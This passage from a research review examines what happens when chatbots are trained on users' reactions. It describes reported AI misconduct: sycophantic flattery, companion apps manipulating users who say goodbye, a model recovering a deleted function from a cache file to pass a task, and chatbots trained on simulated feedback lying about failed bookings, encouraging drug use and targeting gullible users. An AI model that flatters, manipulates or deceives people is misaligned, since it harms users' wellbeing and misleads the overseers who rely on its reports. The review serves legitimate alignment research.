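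The argument works best when users can see the failure and their reactions reach the developers. If Composer's code crashes, the user will probably paste the error into the chat, and Cursor can count it against the agent. But code can run without errors and still contain a security flaw. A user may also keep a mediocre edit because replacing it is too much work. In both cases the edit stays in the code and looks like a success.

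Cursor's examples give the argument only limited support. The developers found through monitoring that the assistant was asking too many clarifying questions, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention any complaints. Each question may seem reasonable to the person who gets it, so the problem may be visible only in the totals.

Developers can also catch hacks in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes artificial tasks in which the model had to rebuild features deleted from a program. In one case, the model recovered part of a deleted function from a leftover cache file, which the developers discovered with the help of automated monitoring tools.

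Meta's users could easily see the unnecessary goodbyes, but they couldn't use a heart to object to them. The version that said goodbye most often also received the most hearts. Han and colleagues found the pattern by reading the replies and counting how often they contained "bye".

GPT-4o is a harder case for Cursor's argument because the early reactions favoured the fault. User feedback, which OpenAI was monitoring, did help to expose it after the full release. But the A/B testers had liked HH, while OpenAI's most vocal users hated it, according to a *New York Times* passage quoted in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*. Measuring only the share of users who prefer a new version can hide such a split, because 90% may prefer it slightly while 10% strongly object.

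Some users also valued the warmth that others found excessive. Fortune (2026) reported that users protested when OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, partly because they found the newer model cold. Only about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, and OpenAI had withdrawn the April update long before. But a reward based on the protesters' reactions would probably have favoured the more agreeable model.

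## Do people react well to replies that serve them badly?

People often react well to replies that serve them badly. In experiments, people gave flattering advice higher ratings and were more willing to come back for it, even though it made them less willing to make peace after a quarrel. Users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked misleading them or making their decisions for them. People also keep writing to companion apps they are trying to leave. But many users want honest criticism, and how far a good reaction can be trusted depends largely on what the user asked for.

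A reply can serve someone badly without containing a mistake. Suppose a user serves a vegetarian guest a stew made with chicken stock, the guest finds out and goes home upset, and the user asks a chatbot whether the guest overreacted. The chatbot could truthfully reply, "You meant well and went to a lot of trouble." The user will probably be grateful for that reply, and may never apologise to the guest.

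### Advice after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often chatbots give this kind of answer. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided they were. On average, 11 leading models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases. The Decoder describes someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

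Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute like these and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives. One version of the chatbot took the user's side about as often as commercial models do, and the other was critical.

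People who talked to the flattering chatbot about a real conflict felt 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, or about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

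Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much.

These reactions are ratings and stated intentions. The researchers didn't analyse the tone of people's next messages, but someone who finds a reply fair and helpful seems likely to answer it warmly, so a reward based on sentiment would probably favour the flattery too.

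The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may have come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them more stubborn. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval.

### Compared with a neutral chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral version, which used a second language model to remove approving language. In one experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation about a conflict with the flattering version blamed the other person no more than the other participants did, and were just as able to see the other side. These results suggest that the earlier comparison with a critical chatbot made flattery look somewhat worse than it is, although Cheng and colleagues measured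 slightly different outcomes.

In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, participants in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, many of which involved a questionable plan such as cutting off a friend. Those with the flattering version found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. By the end, though, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), even though they spent no less time with other people. This is probably because they had come to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by friends and family.

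In another experiment, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A reward for continued conversation would still have counted their choice as a success.

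More flattery doesn't always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and stay respectful, two others had instructions to flatter, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user argued for wrong answers to factual questions. The objective version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most flattering version 9%.

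Participants gave the objective version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. The flattering versions did no better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agrees with people a lot. Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the objective version expressed it. If people disliked the wording, developers could close part of the satisfaction gap without making the model less honest.

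A reward based on satisfaction would have favoured the less accurate model, while a reward for keeping the conversation going would hardly have distinguished the two. People exchanged about as many messages with the objective version (3.6 per discussion) as with the ordinary one (3.4). However, the study paid people to hold these discussions and capped them at seven exchanges, so the objective version might do worse with users who are free to leave.

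### What Claude's users approved of

The experiments show what people do when researchers give them flattery. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful patterns in ordinary use, in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They searched for three risks:

- **Distorted beliefs:** Claude confirms something false or unfounded, such as a user's belief that the government is following them.
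- **Distorted value judgements:** the user leaves moral verdicts to Claude, for instance on whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Distorted actions:** the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write to an ex-partner, and follows the instructions.

A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

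Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those about software. These figures measure potential for harm. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not return to say so.

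Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three risks, conversations classified as moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values, probably because those signs often included regret.

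This comparison has weaknesses. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation. Still, if users had noticed these risks and disliked them, the ratings should have been lower.

Anthropic's training signal was less skewed than users' thumbs ratings. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference and had a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) choose among up to 32 replies. Choosing from more replies didn't change how likely the selected one was to encourage deference, so the preference model neither rewarded the problem much nor corrected it.

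The study's summaries of users' behaviour suggest how their next messages would score. People who received a ready-made message for a partner responded with phrases such as "perfect" and "I'll send this". Some who had come to believe in a conspiracy told Claude, "you've opened my eyes". Any of the methods for finding feedback in chat logs would probably count these as praise. The regret came later, in remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". A one-turn reward would reward the draft for the praise and penalise whichever reply came just before the regret.

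### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps provide the clearest example of a user's next message being a poor measure of satisfaction. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six real apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

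On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to a goodbye were manipulative. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon or said they would suffer, others hinted at something the user would miss, and a few role-played physically holding the user back. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, gave no manipulative replies.

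The audit doesn't show how the companions acquired this behavior. A reward for continued conversation could produce it, but so could a character's instructions or the fiction in a model's training data. Chai has described rewarding its chatbots for further messages more openly than any other company, and it had the lowest rate of the five.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at any point after that.

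| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
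| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The hint of one more thing kept them by making them curious. Anger helped explain the extra messages people sent after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time they spent, a pattern consistent with people sending a quick protest.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back. In about 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of people were polite, 31% were curious and 15% objected, with some messages fitting more than one group. Even among those whose companion had grabbed them by the arm, 44% answered politely. One person whose companion kept pleading wrote, "You take care of yourself too."

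All of these messages would count as successes under Pang and colleagues' "replied" rule or Meta's *p*(continue), while the friendly farewell would usually count as a failure. Checking sentiment would exclude some of the angry messages but not the polite ones. "You take care of yourself too" is positive and six words long, so it would probably pass even the stricter sentiment rule from the BlenderBot experiments.

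When 1,137 other people each read one of these replies in a made-up exchange, the arm-grabbing and the pleading made them much more inclined to stop using the app. The hint of one more thing had no such effect, although people recognised it as manipulative. It was also the tactic that kept people longest, so a reward that also counted later use might not remove it.

### The case for trusting users

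Many people do want to hear the truth. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, 45% preferred the neutral or the challenging chatbot, and those who chose the challenging one often called it the most objective. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who noticed the flattery and wrote, "It's really annoying, and I can't trust its evaluation." Other users valued the support and used ChatGPT as an accessible substitute for therapy.

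People don't follow bad advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. This skepticism offers some protection against obviously bad replies, but less against flattery, which may come with good reasons for doing what the user already wanted to do.

It isn't always a bad sign when people enjoy talking to a companion. De Freitas and colleagues found earlier that companions can relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. But *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, partly through less contact with other people. This link doesn't prove that the companions caused the lower well-being, since people whose social lives are getting worse may also turn to a chatbot more.

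It is also unclear who should decide what is good for a user. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, nobody established who had been right in the 800 real conflicts. Some participants presumably had nothing to apologise for, and the critical chatbot may have talked them into apologising anyway. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces the user's values with its own can be disempowering, even when the aim is to help. They don't consider deference harmful in itself, and acknowledge that the thumbs-up ratings may partly reflect users' lasting wish to defer.

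This is a good reason for a chatbot not to overrule people in conversation, but a weaker reason to train on their reactions. A user who wants encouragement can get it by asking. If a developer rewards replies for pleasing users with encouragement, everyone gets more of it, including people who asked for an honest opinion. A fairer way to respect users' judgement is to ask what they think of the advice once they know how it turned out.

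### How much the request matters

Reactions are most informative when users can check a reply immediately, as when they ask for a shorter email. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised their own emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, but the tasks were easy and people could ignore bad suggestions.

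Checking a reply also takes skill. A beginner can see a program's output but may not know what it should look like. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices debugged machine-learning programs with a chatbot's help. Those given a highly sycophantic version relied on it too much and did poorly, and most participants didn't notice the sycophancy.

When the result comes later, an immediate reaction measures what the user expects, and the reply can change that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe this as the difference between foresight and hindsight. In simplified form, the two values are

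foresight = Σ *b*(*s*) *U*(*s*) and hindsight = Σ *P*(*s*) *U*(*s*),

where *s* is a possible state of the world, *U*(*s*) is how good the outcome would be for the user, *b*(*s*) is how likely the user thinks *s* is after reading the reply, and *P*(*s*) is how likely it really is. Suppose a television is worth 1 to a buyer if it has an 8K screen and −1 if it doesn't, and the real chance that it does is 10%. If a chatbot convinces the buyer that the chance is 90%, the purchase looks worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but it is really worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The chatbot has raised the buyer's satisfaction by changing *b* and done nothing about *P*.

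Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants on the immediate satisfaction of simulated customers, and satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. Collecting the feedback after the customers had seen a simulated outcome largely corrected the problem. The outcome of advice about a quarrel, a job or an investment also comes after the user has reacted, but it may take months and the user may never report it.

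Waiting for later reactions helps less when the reply changes what the user wants. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it colder or more relationship-seeking. More than 2,000 British adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, so the early ratings overstated how much more engaging people would find these versions later.

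Users of the warm versions also grew more attached. They were sadder when conversations ended, increasingly so over the month, and became more interested in seeking AI companionship. Yet they felt less and less understood, and the conversations brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social health. A reward for coming back would favour the warm versions because they created a desire, even though they didn't satisfy it.

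Asking these users later what they want would not settle the question, because the chatbot has helped shape their answer. The same is true of the Claude users who adopted false beliefs, most of whom expressed no regret. For such requests, a developer needs evidence other than the user's reaction, such as a comparison of well-being between randomly assigned groups.

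## What does rewarding the user's reaction change compared with rewarding a rating?

Rewarding the user's reaction means a reply can also earn reward by changing what the user believes, feels or wants before they write their next message. A paid rater's score doesn't depend on the reply's effect on the user. The training algorithm can stay the same, so this change is easy to overlook.

Developers also have to choose a horizon, meaning how many later turns count towards a reply's reward. A longer horizon can favour manipulation or honesty, depending on which replies the model can write.

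### Three objectives

An objective is the quantity that training tries to raise. In bandit RLHF, it is the expected rating,

*J*(rating) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)],

where *x* is the conversation so far, *y* is the reply, and E is the average over the training conversations and the policy's replies to them. With a one-turn reward, it is the expected reaction score,

*J*(reaction) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*, *m*)].

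This average also covers the messages *m* that users might send next. Their probabilities, P(*m* | *x*, *y*), depend on the reply.

Multi-turn optimisation adds up the scores from the rest of the conversation:

*J*(conversation) = E[*r*(*x*₀, *y*₀, *m*₀) + γ *r*(*x*₁, *y*₁, *m*₁) + γ² *r*(*x*₂, *y*₂, *m*₂) + …].

The subscripts count turns, and each new *x* consists of the previous *x*, *y* and *m*. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. If γ is 0.9, a score ten turns later counts for about 35% of its value. If γ is 0, only the first reaction counts, so the objective is the same as the one-turn objective.

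### From the reply to the score

With a paid rater, the reply affects the score like this:

reply → rater's judgement → score

With a user-reaction reward computed from the next message, the chain is longer:

reply → user's state of mind → next message → score

The user's state of mind covers everything that influences what they write, such as what they have understood, how they feel and whether they still have a question. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls it the "cognitive state" and includes beliefs, emotions and preferences. A reply from a model trained on ratings also changes its reader's state of mind, but that change never affects the score.

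Carroll and colleagues point out that feedback from a third party also creates an incentive to influence, but the target is the rater instead of the user. They note that ordinary RLHF can reward a model for flattering raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information from them. These habits may then mislead users too. But a rater usually has guidelines, no personal stake in the conversation and no reason to come back the next day, so manipulating the rater's feelings brings less reward.

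A rating given by the user also depends on the user's state of mind, so the thumbs-up reward in OpenAI's GPT-4o update counts as a user reaction here.

### Why the algorithm stays the same

For a single conversation *x*, the one-turn objective is

*J* = Σ π(*y* | *x*) Σ P(*m* | *x*, *y*) *r*(*x*, *y*, *m*),

where the first sum runs over replies and the second over next messages. The second sum is the average score that a reply earns across all the reactions it might get. It depends only on *x* and *y*, so we can call it

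*g*(*x*, *y*) = Σ P(*m* | *x*, *y*) *r*(*x*, *y*, *m*).

Training changes the model's parameters, which affect π but not the user's probabilities or the scoring rule. Since ∇π = π ∇ log π, the gradient is

∇*J* = Σ *g*(*x*, *y*) ∇π(*y* | *x*) = E[*g*(*x*, *y*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)].

In bandit RLHF it is

∇*J* = E[*r*(*x*, *y*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)],

so the only difference is the score in front. Training on a one-turn reward is still a bandit problem, with one conversation, one reply and one number.

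The software doesn't need *g* itself. It can use the score of the one message the user actually sent, which gives the right update on average, although the update from any single message is noisy.

A rating records what the rater thought of the text. The average *g* includes P(*m* | *x*, *y*), so it depends on how the reply changes what the user writes next. Two replies with equally good advice can have different values of *g* because one leaves the user flattered or curious. The gradient does not distinguish between reward that comes from flattery and reward that comes from good advice.

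### A candid reply, a flattering reply and a hook

In the earlier example, a host who served chicken stock to a vegetarian guest asks whether the guest overreacted. Suppose a warm next message scores 1, a neutral one 0.5, and a complaint or silence 0. If a flattering reply draws a warm message 60% of the time and a neutral one 30% of the time, its average score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The table compares it with a candid reply and a hook, which is a reply that holds something back so the user will ask for it. All the numbers are invented. The last column adds the next-message score to the discounted scores from later turns.

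| Reply | Rating | Next-message score | Discounted later scores | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid: "Your guest had good reason to be upset. An apology would help." | 0.80 | 0.55 | 1.80 | 2.35 |
| Flattering: "You meant well and went to a lot of trouble." | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.95 |
| Hook: "I noticed something odd about your guest's reaction. Want to know what?" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

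Each objective favours a different reply. Raters prefer the candid reply. The flattering reply gets the warmest immediate response, but the quarrel continues and the host has less reason to thank the chatbot later. The hook gets a slightly better first reaction than the candid reply and then keeps the host asking questions.

If the hook is unavailable, perhaps because a filter blocks it, flattery still earns the higher one-turn reward, 0.75 against 0.55. But candour now earns more over the whole conversation, 2.35 against 1.95, because the host apologises, makes up with the guest and comes back pleased.

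Giving later turns less weight doesn't solve the problem when the hook is available. If we multiply the later scores by a weight between 0 and 1, flattery scores highest for weights below about 0.19, and the hook scores highest above that. Candour never scores highest, because the hook outscores it on both the next message and the later ones. Without the hook, candour overtakes flattery at a weight of one third.

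Carroll and colleagues describe both effects of a longer horizon. In one example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he initially hates. Leaving him alone earns 10 points per step. The first conspiracy theory loses 100 points but converts him, and each one after that earns 100. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20 points and converting him earns 0, but over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and converting him earns 100. They also prove that, in a simple model where a user can change permanently from one state to another, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile if it raises the long-run average reward.

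Their second example has the opposite result. Clickbait gets a higher reward than ordinary news at first, but it disillusions the user and lowers later rewards. A recommender that looks only one step ahead shows clickbait, and a longer horizon prevents this. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

Shortening the horizon to one step would remove the reward for converting Bob to a belief in conspiracies. But if he already believed in them, the recommender would still favour showing him more, because it would still be rewarded for going along with whatever the user already believes.

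### How fixed histories limit credit

In multi-turn optimisation, the credit for the reply at turn *t* is

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ *r*ₜ₊₁ + γ² *r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r*ₜ is the score of the reaction to that reply. If a reply pays off six turns later, *G*ₜ includes the payoff.

A reply gets no credit for later reactions when training fixes the conversation history and lets the model write only the last reply, as Meta did with its characters. Suppose the host takes the candid advice and, six messages later, writes that the apology went well. With a one-turn reward, the credit goes to whatever the chatbot said just before, perhaps a remark about side dishes. The candid reply is part of *x* by then, so its probability isn't in the calculation. It may have its own training example, but there it gets only the 0.55 from the user's next message. Likewise, the hook gets 0.60 and nothing for the questions that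 follow.

The histories may also differ from the conversations the model will have. *Regressing the Relative Future* calls this covariate shift. The model trains on conversations that another policy produced, then has to continue conversations that its own replies have shaped. The researchers instead have the model talk to a simulated user, write two different replies at some point, and continue both conversations to the end. On average, the difference between the two final scores equals the difference in value between the two replies. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way outperformed a 70-billion-parameter one in long conversations, although a language model played the user throughout.

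When feedback comes from raters, training on one turn at a time has the practical drawback that they must judge every turn. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* notes this requirement and calls the approach a naive extension of ordinary RLHF. The user's next message provides something close to a judgement of each turn without raters.

### When one turn imitates many

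Fixed histories don't help if the score itself accounts for what happens later, as in Jiang and colleagues' system. Carroll and colleagues give an older example from YouTube, which in 2016 chose videos one at a time by how much each was expected to add to the viewer's total watch time for the session, including time spent on later videos. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly deploying and retraining such a system leads to the same policy as full reinforcement learning if its predictions are accurate enough.

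Even a score that depends only on the next message can have this effect. Suppose the user writes again with probability *p* after every reply, whatever happened earlier. The chatbot always sends a first reply, sends a second with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of replies is

1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*).

If *p* is the probability that the user writes again after each reply, raising *p* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the average conversation from 5 replies to 10. A developer who rewards only whether the user writes again, as with Meta's *p*(continue), would therefore lengthen conversations even though the reward doesn't measure length.

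The result depends on which reaction the developer rewards. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022) studies users who stay if they click on a recommendation and may leave if they don't. In an invented example, users click on celebrity gossip 60% of the time, and half of those who don't click leave. The probability of staying after each item is therefore 0.8, and users on average see 5 items and click on 3. Users click on local news 50% of the time, but a fifth of those who don't click leave. The probability of staying is then 0.9, and users on average see 10 items and click on 5. A one-turn reward for clicks favours gossip, while a one-turn reward for staying or a reward for all the clicks in a visit favours local news.

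The imitation fails when a reply changes how the user responds later. Suppose a provocative reply gets an answer 95% of the time but annoys the user, so *p* falls to 0.7 for the rest of the conversation. The expected length is 1 + 0.95/(1 − 0.7), or about 4.2 replies. An ordinary reply that keeps *p* at 0.8 leads to 5. The provocative reply earns a higher one-turn reward on average, even though it shortens the conversation. Real users seem to fall somewhere in between, since Chai's reward for continuing lengthened conversations but wasn't the best at bringing people back.

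### Instrumental control incentives

The difference between rewarding a rating and rewarding a reaction is an instrumental control incentive, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define in *Agent Incentives* as an incentive to influence a variable as a means of getting reward. Their definition covers problems with a single decision, including contextual bandits, so it applies directly to one-turn rewards.

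Let *U* be the reward and *X* some feature of the world, such as the user's state of mind. Start with the reply that maximises the expected reward. Now keep that reply but give *X* the value it would have had after a different reply, *d*. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy,

E[*U* with *X* set as if the reply had been *d* | *x*] ≠ E[*U* | *x*].

In the host's case, flattery is the best reply under the one-turn reward and scores 0.75. Suppose the reply affects the host's next message only through their state of mind. If we keep the flattering reply but give the host the state of mind that a candid reply would have produced, the expected score falls to 0.55. The one-turn reward therefore creates an instrumental control incentive on the host's state of mind.

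Under the rating objective, candour scores highest, at 0.80. Changing the host's state of mind doesn't affect this score, because the rater never hears from the host. The objective therefore creates no incentive to change the host's state of mind, although it does create one to change the rater's.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an instrumental control incentive on a variable can arise exactly when the causal diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision through that variable to the reward. The two chains at the start of this section therefore show where such an incentive can arise.

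For a control incentive to exist, the chatbot must also be able to affect the variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately but may have no way to make that happen. A user who was in a good mood before the conversation may write warmer messages, but no reply can change that earlier mood, so the chatbot has no control incentive on it.

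Finding an incentive in a diagram doesn't show how strong it is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, or whether acting on it would be bad. A clear explanation earns a warm message by changing the user's state of mind, just as flattery does, so a reward computed from the message alone can't reliably separate the incentive to teach from the incentive to flatter.

Removing the incentive to influence users doesn't guarantee safety either. A model trained on ratings may still make users overconfident because raters like a confident style. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose objectives that don't reward a model for what it gains by changing things like users' preferences, but they warn that such changes can still occur as side effects.

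### Training without a live user

Developers often train a chatbot on predicted reactions instead of live ones. A reward model like those of Pang and colleagues or Nie and colleagues is an estimate of *g*(*x*, *y*), so during training the chain becomes

reply → predicted reaction → score

The reward no longer depends on the live user, which in theory removes the instrumental control incentive on the user's state of mind. Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar change for a recommender that might manipulate people's opinions to get more clicks. They would reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts. That model, they say, must predict what the original user would click on, without including the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. One way to do this is to train it on posts that people saw individually.

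A chatbot that learns from next messages can't easily meet this condition, because its reply has already affected the user by the time they write the next message. Flattery earns 0.75 in the example because people respond well to it, and an accurate reward model will predict 0.75 too. Training on the predicted reward therefore favours the same reply as training on live users.

Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition that covers this case. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it changes people's states of mind compared with a system that does nothing, whether the change is a means to reward or a side effect. This definition is more useful for chatbots because flattery affects the user in the same way whether the score came from a person or a prediction.

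When a reward model's prediction replaces the user's actual reaction, the chatbot can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, and no user is there during training to object. Meta's assistant, for example, learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. More data from the same logs can correct some of those mistakes, but it can't show how users would have responded if the reply had left their state of mind unchanged.

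## Can a model learn to manipulate people when only one reply is rewarded?

A model can learn to manipulate people when only one reply is rewarded, at least when language models play the users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot on simulated users' ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, claim that failed bookings had succeeded and endorse political violence. In half of the settings, the conversation ended after one reply and one rating, so no later turn could have rewarded the harm. When only 2% of users responded well to harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognise them and treated everyone else normally. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found related but mostly milder effects.

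### Four settings and a simulated rating

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. They had Claude write 128,000 opening situations.

| Setting | Opening situations | Ratings per conversation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | 1 | To encourage drinking, theft, violence and drug use |
| Political questions | 12,800 | 1 | To agree with users, however extreme their views |
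| Booking help | 12,800 | 2 | To lie about failed bookings or talk users out of them |
| Action advice | 25,600 | 2 | To play down risks so that more users took them |

In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and a language model rated every reply from the user's point of view. The reward was the probability-weighted average of ratings from 1 to 10, much like Peng and colleagues' average grade. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO, and repeated the process with the new version until the ratings stopped rising.

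The researchers therefore used a one-turn reward for therapy talk and political questions. In the other two settings, they averaged the ratings of two replies, so a reply could also benefit from the next reply's rating.

The reward never depended on what users wrote. But someone who would rate encouragement to gamble 9 out of 10 would probably also write back gratefully, so a reward for warm next messages would favour the same reply. It would be a noisier signal than a rating, because most real messages don't include a judgement of the reply.

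### What the chatbot learned

In one therapy conversation, a chef who had once overdosed on heroin asked about taking a small hit before a food critic's visit. The trained chatbot called it a great idea. It also advised a pharmacist with a gambling habit on how to sell medicine from work without anyone noticing.

In the booking help task, the booking software always failed, and users couldn't see the error. The chatbot told a couple that it had reserved their anniversary table at a rooftop restaurant. In other conversations it asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or suggested that the trip might not be worth it. Users would have discovered the lie only after giving their ratings.

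In the action-advice scenarios, simulated users were unsure whether to take a risk. For example, a transplant patient wondered about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and the chatbot suggested taking a break. The simulation assumed that anyone who took such a risk would enjoy it, which could raise the next rating, so this harm depended on a second turn. Exploratory runs with up to 10 turns caused little more harm than runs with one or two, but the training was unstable, so these runs don't show that training over more turns is safe.

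The model often agreed with users on political questions even before training, and training made it agree more. When a user asked whether violence was sometimes necessary, the trained model praised Stalin.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the training method could not plan a deception. It sampled replies at random and reinforced those that scored well, and small differences between ordinary replies were enough to produce the behaviour.

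The experiment's set-up made some of this easy to learn. In the therapy conversations, the rating model's instructions stated that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm the harmful decision. In the booking conversations, they stated that the user disliked errors, and the chatbot's own instructions pointed out that users wouldn't know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. The experiment therefore can't show how often real people would reward such replies, but it does show that the model's earlier safety training gave little protection once the feedback favoured harmful replies.

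### Why 2% of users were enough

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every therapy user would approve of harmful advice, so they created two groups. "Gameable" users rated such advice highly, while the others wanted the chatbot to discourage them. A stored profile described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful advice about as often as when the share was larger. In one comparison, a man wrote that he had shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife. When his profile described him as independent, the chatbot offered to help him explore the causes of his anger. When it described him as gullible, the chatbot told him his wife needed to be more submissive.

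The one-turn objective explains why the share matters so little. If the profile is part of the conversation *x*, the expected reward is

*J* = *s* × *J*(gameable) + (1 − *s*) × *J*(others),

where *s* is the share of gameable users. The chatbot can reply differently to each group, so it can raise one part without lowering the other. A smaller *s* leaves fewer examples to learn from but doesn't change which reply scores best with each group. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the researchers suggest that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share. For a service with 100 million users, 2% is two million people.

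If the chatbot can't tell gameable users from others, the effect of encouraging everyone on its average rating depends on *s*, the share of users who are gameable. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 6. Encouraging everyone then raises the average only if 4*s* > 6(1 − *s*), so more than 60% of users must be gameable.

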